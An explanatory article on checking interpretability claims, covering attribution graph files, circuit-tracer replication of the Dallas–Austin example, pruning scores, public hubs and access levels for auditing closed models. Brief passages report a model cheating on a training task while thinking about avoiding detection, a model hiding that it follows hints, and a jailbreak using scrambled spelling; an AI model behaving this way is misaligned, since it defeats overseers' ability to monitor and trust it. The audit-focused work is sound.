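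The example throughout is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that answers "Austin" may have first worked out that the state is Texas, and an attribution graph should show whether it did.

### What a valid file contains

The "Anthropic Attribution Graph" schema (version 1.0.0) in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires every file to have four parts.

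| Part | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | Graph name (`slug`), model label (`scan`), prompt, prompt split into tokens | Addresses of the transcoders, name and version of the program, creator, date, generation and pruning settings, where to find examples for each feature |
| `nodes` | Two identifiers, feature number, layer, token position, node type, text label (`clerp`) | Activation, influence on the output |
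| `links` | Source node, target node, weight | |
| `qParams` (the saved view) | Nothing, but the part itself must be there | Pinned nodes, groups of nodes, the last node clicked |

A viewer can draw the graph from the required fields alone, placing each node by its layer and token, connecting the nodes and printing the labels. But an edge's weight depends on the source feature's activity and decoder, the target feature's encoder and the model's attention patterns, and a valid file can omit all of these. The optional settings would help a reader rebuild the graph, though the schema describes them as "only for information purposes". A file with invented weights would also pass validation.

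The most serious omission is the name of the transcoders. The `scan` field could in principle identify them, but Neuronpedia uses it only for the model. The package page for *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library most people use to make these graphs, lists three sets of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B: a per-layer set from Gemma Scope and two cross-layer sets, one with 426,000 features and the other with 2.5 million. Three graphs, each made with a different set, could have identical required metadata.

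This has already caused confusion over which set the Dallas graph uses. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *circuit-tracer* library, write that they used the set with 2.5 million features. That set has about 96,000 features per layer, yet none of the 22 feature nodes pinned in the graph they link to has a number above 15,589. The smaller cross-layer set and the per-layer set both have about 16,000 features per layer, so the numbers fit either one. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page lists the graph under the per-layer set, so that is probably the one used. A filled-in `source_urls` field would have made this inference unnecessary.

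An auditor can still run some checks on the file alone. Every link should connect two nodes that exist, and the token list should match the prompt. Links should never run from a later layer or token to an earlier one. Error nodes should have no incoming links, because they represent what the transcoders failed to capture. These checks catch a broken export but can't show that the weights are right.

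The examples used to interpret a feature are usually stored outside the graph file. The file can link to Neuronpedia's feature pages or to the lab's own server. If the examples are on the lab's server, the lab could change them after publishing the graph, or the server could go offline, so it makes sense to save a copy.

### A numbering rule that is easy to get wrong

Each feature node has a whole number in its `feature` field. If the graph uses Neuronpedia's feature pages, this number must encode both the layer $l$ and the feature's number $f$ within that layer, by a rule called Cantor pairing:

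$$n = \frac{(l+f)(l+f+1)}{2} + f$$

For layer 5 and feature 1234, $l+f$ is 1,239, the fraction is 768,180, and $n$ is 769,414. Decoding $n$ starts with finding the largest whole number $w$ for which $w(w+1)/2$ does not exceed $n$. Then $f = n - w(w+1)/2$ and $l = w - f$.

A program that swaps the two arguments writes 768,185, which decodes to feature 5 of layer 1234. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers, but the schema accepts any whole number. Swapping layer 5 and feature 12 is worse because the result decodes to feature 5 of layer 12, which exists, so the viewer would show the wrong examples without warning. Only the first 26 features in each layer can cause this undetected error.

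Other numbering systems are in use. The schema's example node uses the plain number 253 for a feature in layer 0, which the pairing rule would decode as feature 0 of layer 22. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* discusses a feature 425104 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Goodfire's transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, and $8 \times 49{,}152 + 31{,}888 = 425{,}104$, so Goodfire apparently numbers features consecutively across layers. The pairing rule would decode the same number as feature 523 of layer 398. Before comparing two files, an auditor should decode a few numbers and check them against the `layer` field.

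### Rebuilding the Dallas graph

Hanna and colleagues designed circuit-tracer to handle everything after transcoder training, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B needs about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a free Google Colab session provides. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Load the model and its transcoders together.** The command is `ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")`. The second name is a shortcut for the per-layer set, so a check on another graph needs the full name of its transcoder repository.
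2. **Attribute.** The command `attribute(model, prompt)` starts from the ten likeliest next tokens, or from fewer if these already make up 95 percent of the probability. For each output token and feature it runs one backward pass through the model, which gives the direct contribution of every earlier node. The package stops at 7,500 features by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the same limit because the remaining features were unlikely to matter and large graphs fit poorly in memory.
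3. **Save the full graph, then prune it.** Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.
4. **Compare nodes and edges.** Match nodes by layer, feature and token position, then compare the weights of the edges that both graphs contain. The start marker counts as position 0, which puts "Dallas" at position 9, so a program that drops the marker shifts every node by one.
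5. **Intervene.** Change the features that the graph presents as important and see whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

The weights may not match to the last digit, because the library can load a model at several levels of numerical precision. Rounding can also push a feature across a pruning threshold, so it's better to compare unpruned graphs if the lab supplies its own. A table of direct effects between 7,500 features has about 56 million entries, or 225 megabytes at four bytes each, which is small enough to send.

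The auditor should also record exactly which software produced the graph. According to *circuit-tracer*'s package page, the default edge threshold in version 0.5.0 is 0.98, while the paper's example code uses 0.95. Version 0.5.0 also came from a different code repository than the one the paper links to, so the name and version number alone do not fully identify the program.

For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues found a group of features related to Texas. They then made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group related to California. In the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, applying the changes in layers 16 to 21. Before the intervention, "Austin" was the most likely next token, with a probability of 44 percent. Afterward, "Sacramento" was the most likely at 30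 percent, and "Austin" fell to 9 percent.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, got similar results in Neuronpedia's browser tool. Suppressing the Texas group made the model output "Albany", the capital of another state. Suppressing the "capital" group made it output "Texas", as if it had skipped the last step from the state to its capital.

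These experiments are good evidence that the Texas features can determine which capital the model names. Because the multipliers are so large, the experiments are weaker evidence of how much those features contributed at their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues often needed such large changes too, and suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only in part. They also warn that, with attention frozen, suppressing a feature is nearly guaranteed to affect the features it connects to directly, since the graph's edges were computed from the same weights. The informative results are the effects further along, on later features and the output.

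### Pruning and the replacement score

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so nobody looks at a whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues decide what to keep by calculating each node's influence on the output. They drop the signs of all the edge weights and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. This gives a table $A$, with targets in rows and sources in columns. The influence along all possible paths is

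$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and each entry of $B$ adds up the strengths of all paths from one node to another. A node's influence is its total effect on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80 percent by default. It then does the same for the remaining edges, with a default of 98 percent. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

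The replacement score is the influence of the input tokens divided by the combined influence of the input tokens and the error nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output "Austin" gets 70 percent of its input from a Texas feature, 20 percent from a capital feature and 10 percent from an error node. The capital feature gets all its input from the tokens, while the Texas feature gets half from the tokens and half from another error node. The tokens' influence is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.55$ and the error nodes' influence is $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the replacement score is $0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.55$.

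A related measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for each node whose direct inputs the graph explains. It is usually higher, because a path that starts at an error node can still pass through several well-explained features.

Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. If an analyst removes the capital feature in the invented example, the replacement score falls from 0.55 to 0.35. A lab that reports a replacement score therefore has to say whether it calculated it before or after pruning.

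Ameisen and colleagues show how much the node threshold matters by pruning the graph of one acronym prompt at four settings:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Two analysts could publish the first and last of these graphs without either being wrong, though one graph has 209 nodes that the other lacks. A reader of the smaller graph could easily conclude that a feature played no part when the threshold had merely excluded it. The saved Dallas graph uses a threshold of 0.6, lower than any in the table.

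The analysts would also group features differently by hand. They usually combine similar features into groups called supernodes, a step that Ameisen and colleagues admit is somewhat subjective. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that automates part of this grouping and produces groups that Neuronpedia can display. Such a method might still group features badly, but another person could repeat it.

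Labels also vary by labelling method. Lin describes a feature in layer 21 that one automatic method labelled as a mixture of locations, political words and code, and a newer method labelled "cities". A feature with that layer and number appears in the Dallas graph, in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". An analyst using the older label might well have left it out.

### What five organisations found

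In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode (which runs Neuronpedia), EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint study of attribution graphs. They describe three implementations besides Anthropic's original: circuit-tracer, which by then supported small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models; Attribute, a separate library released by EleutherAI; and code Goodfire wrote to study GPT-2. Neuronpedia's users had generated over 7,000 graphs.

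Hanna and colleagues reproduced findings that included the intermediate Texas step and a result about language. Gemma 2 2B normally continues in Spanish when given the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. When they reversed the features for Spanish, it continued in English.

The replications were not fully independent. Two of the four people behind the circuit-tracer paper work at Anthropic, and the other two did the work as Anthropic fellows. Lin adds that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method correctly. This help probably prevented mistakes, but it makes the replications weak evidence of whether someone could succeed from the published description alone.

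Goodfire's experiment is especially useful because earlier researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Those researchers found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built the graph with its own code and found features that clearly respond to larger numbers.

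But the details differed. One of the most influential features promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another works only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire found these features through a single prompt, so some specialisation is unsurprising, and it suggests that many similar features may cover other ranges. The transcoder's features were on the right topic but may divide the computation differently from the model.

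#### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A lab has to choose between transcoders that each write to one layer and cross-layer transcoders, which take more compute. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two kinds on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores for the same number of active features, even when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic.

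The difference can be large on a single prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, though their completeness scores are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. An auditor who rebuilt a cross-layer graph with per-layer transcoders might blame the lab for a difference caused by the change of transcoder.

Cross-layer graphs are also easier to read. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. If the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism despite its higher score.

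The joint study also found that better reconstruction does not always give a better graph. Skip transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately than ordinary per-layer transcoders but did not clearly improve replacement scores. The researchers suspect the skip transcoders' direct path from input to output carries errors forward from earlier layers.

A fine-tuning test gave a similar result. The researchers replaced all of GPT-2's MLPs with skip transcoders, left out the error corrections and trained the transcoders further to make the whole system's predictions match the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and reconstruction error hardly changed. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

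The drop is small and comes from one kind of transcoder on one old model, and the researchers say a different balance of training goals might avoid it. Still, the test shows that a replacement model can get better at copying the original model's answers without its features explaining more of the computation. A lab that reports only how well its replacement model predicts the next token therefore omits the most important measure for its graphs, which is how much of the computation the features explain.

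#### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. These may well include the cases an auditor cares about most. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. An analyst can't simply ignore the error nodes either, since removing them from a related kind of graph severely disrupts the model, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

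Each graph also explains only one prompt. An auditor can make graphs for prompts about other cities and compare them by hand, but the joint study leaves merging graphs automatically to future work.

Transcoders can also lose the geometric structure of a model's representations. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a method like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits, probably because transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its shape. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Ameisen and colleagues see their features as more and less precise versions of the helix method. But the graph can't support a claim that the model adds by looking up answers.

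### Adding attention to the format

Freezing attention can hide why a model chose its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the original kind of graph has an edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer, which shows only that the model copied the letter.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill this gap. An attention head decides how much a token at position $q$ should draw on an earlier token at position $k$ by calculating a score from the two residual streams. Writing each stream as a sum of features splits the score into pairs:

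$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for offsets and errors}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams, $W_{QK}$ is the head's scoring matrix, $a_i^{q}$ and $a_j^{k}$ are the activities of features $i$ and $j$ at the two positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Each term is the amount by which that pair of features raised or lowered the score. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

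For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to features for "correct answer" on the correct option. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. The method doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, since a high score at one position matters only relative to the scores at other positions. It also uses dictionaries on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for that one prompt.

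OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia could generate graphs using these replacements for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs have a new type of node for attention features, and selecting one shows the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. The Dallas graph is now available in this form too.

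Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that it uses far fewer attention connections. On ten graphs, the new model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 percent of the attribution through attention. This makes graphs easier to read, but auditors benefit only if the lab has trained its released model this way.

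Version 1.0.0 of the schema only partly supports these additions. A node's type is free text, so a file with attention nodes can pass validation. But a link has fields only for its source, target and weight, with no standard place for the contributions of heads or pairs of features. The field for Neuronpedia's feature pages takes only one set, but the OpenMOSS graphs need two. The schema allows extra fields, so a lab can add its own, though another group's program may ignore them and draw the graph without the attention data.

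## What public hubs let anyone check, and the gap to closed models

Anyone can rebuild the Dallas graph because Gemma 2 2B, its transcoders and the graph itself are all on public sites. Hubs are sites that store the files interpretability work produces, and some also run the models. The three that matter most to an outside checker in late 2026 are Neuronpedia, Hugging Face and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). They allow a great deal of checking on open-weight models, but none has the weights of Claude or of Google's closed Gemini models.

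### What the hubs hold

Hugging Face is mainly a file store. Labs and hobbyists upload models, dictionaries and transcoders to named repositories, and programs download them by name. Every change to a repository gets its own revision code, so a checker can request the exact version someone used earlier if that person recorded the code.

Neuronpedia hosts running models alongside over five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. Visitors can see the text that most strongly activates a feature, test the feature on new text, steer a model or generate an attribution graph. They can also search more than 50 million features by label or by running a sentence through a model. All of this also works through an API. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

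In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software behind these services. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it offers the same 34 hook points for every architecture it supports, so the names no longer differ between architectures. Lin's team also compared its outputs with those of other interpretability engines on more than 50 models and found several incorrect outputs in the other engines. Some published measurements may therefore be wrong because of the engine rather than the researchers, and running an important measurement on two engines is an easy precaution against this.

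### Sending an experiment to another machine

Large models are hard to study even when their weights are public, because a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much better open models had come out by then.

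NDIF keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs, and researchers send their experiments to the models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among them, and users can have other models deployed on demand, including checkpoints saved partway through training. The experiments use NNsight, an open-source library that lets a user write ordinary code inside a marked block:

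```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
    layer.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

This example, adapted from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, sets three neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the last token. This inverts the meaning of the model's completion, for example from "truth" to "lie".

In the paper's design, NNsight doesn't run the block immediately. It records the operations as an intervention graph, a small computation that connects to the model's own. Let $V$ be the values in the model's computation and $A$ its operations, and let $V'$ and $A'$ be the values and operations the user adds. The connections are

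$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the user's operations, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry results back into the model. An edit can read from layer 5 and write to layer 9, but not the reverse, because it would then depend on its own result. NNsight saves the graph as JSON and sends it to NDIF. NDIF's servers run the model with the user's operations inserted and return only the values the user marked with `.save()`. Without `remote=True`, the same experiment runs on the user's own computer.

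The JSON file would suit an auditor well because it describes a whole experiment in a form that someone else can rerun. But the package page for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* describes a newer design, which captures the user's code and runs it in a separate thread that waits for the model to compute each value it needs. A record of an experiment should now include the code and the library's version number.

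According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, but NDIF's free computing requires an account and a US affiliation or collaborator.

### Checking one feature label

Anyone could check, for example, feature 1524 in a layer-15 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Its Neuronpedia label, written by GPT-4o-mini, is "references to updates and design-related content in the context of comics or furniture". Comics and furniture have little in common, so there is reason to doubt the label.

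1. **Read the examples.** Neuronpedia looked for them in 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would have fired about 31 times, so the label of a rare feature may rest on very few cases. Passages this short also can't show a feature that needs a long context.
2. **Test new text.** The checker writes passages about comics and furniture, along with controls about software updates and fashion design, and decides in advance which should activate the feature. The feature's page can run them.
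3. **Recompute the values.** The checker downloads the dictionary, loads it with SAELens and collects the layer-15 activations, on a local computer or through NDIF. The results should match Neuronpedia's token by token, apart from rounding. If they all differ by the same factor, the scaling is probably wrong, while an irregular mismatch suggests the wrong layer or model version.
4. **Intervene.** If the feature has activity $a$ and direction $d$, the checker replaces the activation $x$ with $x - a\,d$ and looks at how the model's predictions change. Removing an unrelated feature of similar strength provides a comparison.

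This procedure covers inspection, recomputation and testing with one's own prompts, and a checker with a good graphics card doesn't have to ask anyone.

### When the training data is public too

Outsiders can use a model's weights to study what it does, but they can rarely tell which training examples taught it to do that. Ai2, a research institute, also publishes the training data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations for its Olmo models. Goodfire used these materials in research it released in June 2026, and Ai2 published an account of that research in September.

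The research concerns preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Ai2's Dolci dataset has about 260,000 such pairs. Goodfire ran both responses through the model before any preference training and compared which features they activated. Because the aim was to predict broad behaviours, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the paper on the method, groups related dictionary features into clusters. For a feature cluster $k$ and a group $m$ of similar prompts, the central quantity is

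$$\bar{\Delta}_{k,m} = \frac{1}{|m|} \sum_{i \in m} \left( a_k(\text{preferred}_i) - a_k(\text{rejected}_i) \right)$$

where $a_k$ is the cluster's activity on a response and $|m|$ is the number of prompts in the group. A positive value predicts that training will push the model toward that concept on such prompts. Goodfire offers a public viewer that shows these differences and marks whether each keeps its sign when the data is split in half.

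Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that its predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in what the models learned ($R^2 = 0.9$). One prediction was that preference training would make models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced this to pairs in which the preferred response accepted the fictional premise and the rejected one refused. It also found a group of pairs that rewarded vivid stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which few people would have thought to test for.

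Goodfire also planted a known fault by adding mentions of goblins to some of the training responses. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half its answers, and Goodfire used the method to identify the cause and remove the effect. Other repairs were less successful. Training had taught the model to invent web links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and Goodfire could only partly reverse this.

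Goodfire sells a platform that uses the method, and Ai2 has an interest in showing that its open models are useful, so independent checks would be welcome. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the suspect pairs, retrain the model and compare it with Ai2's official checkpoints. Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that removing the flagged pairs reduced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B by 63 percent, while swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced it by 78 percent.

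Other researchers have since tested variants of Goodfire's activation-based methods on supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates example answers. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, they removed the highest-scoring examples from a set of 25,000, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. Many broad behaviours came back even when they trained on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples alone. Refusing requests was the main exception. Goodfire's clearest success also involved refusals, so these results don't refute its work, but they suggest that the approach won't work for every behaviour. The researchers could run these experiments because Ai2's data was public.

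Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible. Outsiders have neither the data nor that version of the model, so they can't test this claim by removing the data and retraining.

### What an open model can show about a closed one

The claims that matter most for safety are about closed production models. For example, Anthropic reports using autoencoders to find that Claude Mythos Preview was internally thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. Outsiders can't check this with the public autoencoders for Gemma and Llama.

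A defender of the lab can argue that replications on open models support the method, and a sceptic can reply that they are irrelevant to what happened inside Mythos. We can put both arguments into a simple formula for the probability that the lab's claim is true:

$$P = m\,r + (1-m)\,b$$

Here $m$ is the probability that the method is sound in general, $r$ is the probability that the claim is true if the method is sound, and $b$ is the probability that it is true if the method is worthless. If $r = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, and replications on open models raise $m$ from 0.6 to 0.9, then $P$ rises from 0.50 to 0.65. So replication is relevant, contrary to what the sceptic says. But even certainty that the method is sound would only raise $P$ to 0.70, the value of $r$, and raising $r$ takes evidence about the closed model.

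The evidence on transfer is encouraging for methods and more mixed for particular findings. Besides the 2025 replications of attribution graphs, the best test so far involves the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, it uses one matrix:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{final}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_{\ell}\, h^{\ell})\right)$$

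Here $h^{\ell}_t$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ measures how much a tiny change in $h^{\ell}_t$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one $t'$, averaged over many texts. $W_U$ is the model's matrix for converting activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. When Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens ranked "spiders" first, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

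Anthropic commissioned a public review of its global workspace paper and shared a draft in advance. The reviewer, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the experiments. Some results should differ because Qwen is a weaker model, according to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*.

The lens transferred to Qwen, but one piece of evidence that models answer some questions in two steps transferred only in part. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then recall Paris, or it might add "capital city" to a general idea of Frenchness. Anthropic found that, in the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer much more effectively than swapping the answer concept, which favours the two-step account. On some of the Qwen prompts the reviewer looked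 at, the two swaps worked about equally well.

A finding on an open model may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere for technical reasons. In Qwen, the team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, and removing them seemed to make the model worse at resolving the ambiguity. The lens can find only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, so English-language models may well have the same concept even though the lens can't show it.

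Failures on small models are especially hard to interpret. Neuronpedia couldn't reproduce planning in poetry with an autoencoder for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a model that small may not plan its rhymes. Lin and colleagues describe a draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts in six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the same caution applies to it.

Outsiders can also use open models to find weaknesses in a method. A commenter on the review wrote down criteria for success, then tested Neuronpedia's public lens for Qwen 2.5 7B on a model known to follow hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour and a simple word-counting method scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the commenter had required. This result should lower confidence in the lens as a detector on any model, including Claude.

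A classifier trained on one model can work well on others in the same family. solarkyle's *jspace lenses* describes a classifier that uses lens readings to predict when Gemma 4 E4B will get a trivia question wrong. It also worked on other Gemma models without retraining, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each model needed its own lens and rescaling of the readings, so transferring the classifier to a closed model would require that model's activations, which no hub has.

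Model size is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The reviewer's team fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, using only four texts. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though the team didn't check it thoroughly.

### Hubs as places to keep evidence

Public hubs were built mainly for research, but an audit may need its evidence to stay available and unchanged for years. In January 2026, Neuronpedia used NNsight for several of its models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). By the end of August, it ran all its production work on interp-engine. Values copied from the site in February and September could therefore come from different software, so a checker should date every saved copy.

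Neuronpedia's files could survive if the site shut down. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the code and four terabytes of data, under a licence that lets others copy both. Even the current collection would fit on one large hard drive. But links in published reports and graph files would stop working unless someone restored the site at the same address.

The hubs also depend on a few funders and on the labs. Neuronpedia's parent organisation, Decode, asks the public for donations, and Neuronpedia names Anthropic among its supporters. Of the nine releases it features most prominently, five come from Anthropic or its fellows and two from Google DeepMind. This dependence gives the labs a lot of influence over which tools exist and which models those tools cover, but little opportunity to distort a check that anyone can repeat on open weights. NDIF's money comes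 from the US National Science Foundation, which announced a $9 million grant. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the grant runs until April 2028.

New kinds of tools make record-keeping harder. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, the Jacobian lens in July, an improved version of that lens in October, and ICA Lens in November. A file format designed that spring would not have covered any of them.

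Jacobian lenses already come in several incompatible forms. The description of Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* repository on Hugging Face names the fitting software but doesn't give each model's revision. The solarkyle collection records the revisions. The *jspace-lenses* collection uses a different file layout and a different method to estimate the matrices. A second repository named *Jacobian Lens* contains lenses that target a different layer from Neuronpedia's.

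Even for the same model, Qwen 3.6 27B, solarkyle fitted a lens on 100 Wikipedia texts, while the reviewer's team mostly used 25 texts from the Pile and targeted the second-to-last layer. Anthropic's tests suggest that ten texts are almost as good as a thousand, so the number may not matter much, but anyone comparing the two lenses would still need to know the source of the texts and the target layer. ktangri's *Jacobian Lens Playground* provides a script that fits a lens and saves a description the playground can read, which is perhaps the beginning of a common format.

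A natural language autoencoder is harder to archive than a lens because it consists of two whole language models. To reproduce an explanation, a checker needs the exact model that generated it, the layer the activations came from, and probably the prompt and sampling settings. The explanations can also be wrong, as Neuronpedia warns its users. Its API allows 120 requests per hour by default, each with up to 16 tokens. That is at most 1,920 tokens per hour, so explaining every token of a 20,000-token coding session would take more than ten hours. Researchers can ask for a higher limit or run the public files themselves.

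## Choosing how much access to the model to ask for

No model hub hosts the weights of Claude or Gemini, so an outsider who doubts a claim about one of them has to ask the developer for access. It makes more sense to work out which operations could refute the claim and ask only for those than to ask for full access. Each extra permission gives the developer another reason to refuse, and many wouldn't help test the claim.

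### Operations and the access they need

Most proposals sort access into levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability of each output token or a few activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds two more terms. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers related information, such as the model's training data, code and internal test results.

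Six operations are enough for most checks of interpretability claims. Reading feature activations requires the least access, since the developer runs its own dictionary on the checker's texts and returns the values. To run a different dictionary, the checker needs the raw activations or a way to upload the dictionary to the developer's servers. Steering requires permission to change the activations. Building attribution graphs requires gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in one number inside the model would change another. Fine-tuning on the checker's data can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Searching the training data doesn't involve running the model.

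| Claim | Operation that could refute it | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| A feature stands for a concept | Read its activity on texts the checker chose | Grey-box: the values of that feature |
| An internal state causes a behaviour | Steer the state up or down and compare the outputs | De facto white-box: writing to activations |
| A circuit explains an output | Take gradients to rebuild the graph, then change its features | De facto white-box: gradients and writing, plus the transcoders |
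| A state occurs at a certain rate | Run the developer's detector and one's own dictionary on a new sample | Grey-box: raw activations, plus cases where the truth is known |
| Certain training data taught a behaviour | Search the data, remove the suspect part and retrain | Outside-the-box, plus a training run |
| The developer looked and found nothing | All of the above, and fine-tuning for hidden abilities | De facto white-box and outside-the-box |

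Nothing in the table requires a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access permits, and full white-box access differs from de facto white-box access only in allowing the weights to be copied. An outsider can therefore leave a copy of the weights out of the request. Proposals such as *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describe interfaces that would expose internal signals while keeping the weights protected.

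### From research needs to access levels

The first detailed study of what outsiders need came from Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to find the minimum access that would let researchers do their work through a controlled interface. They distinguish 19 forms of access in five categories:

- **Sampling:** getting outputs automatically, seeing the scores and probabilities behind them, and choosing the algorithm that picks each token.
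- **Fine-tuning:** supervised training, training with a loss function the researcher wrote, and reinforcement learning.
- **Inspecting:** parameters, activations and attention, gradients, embeddings and the residual stream, and the results of custom calculations on any of these.
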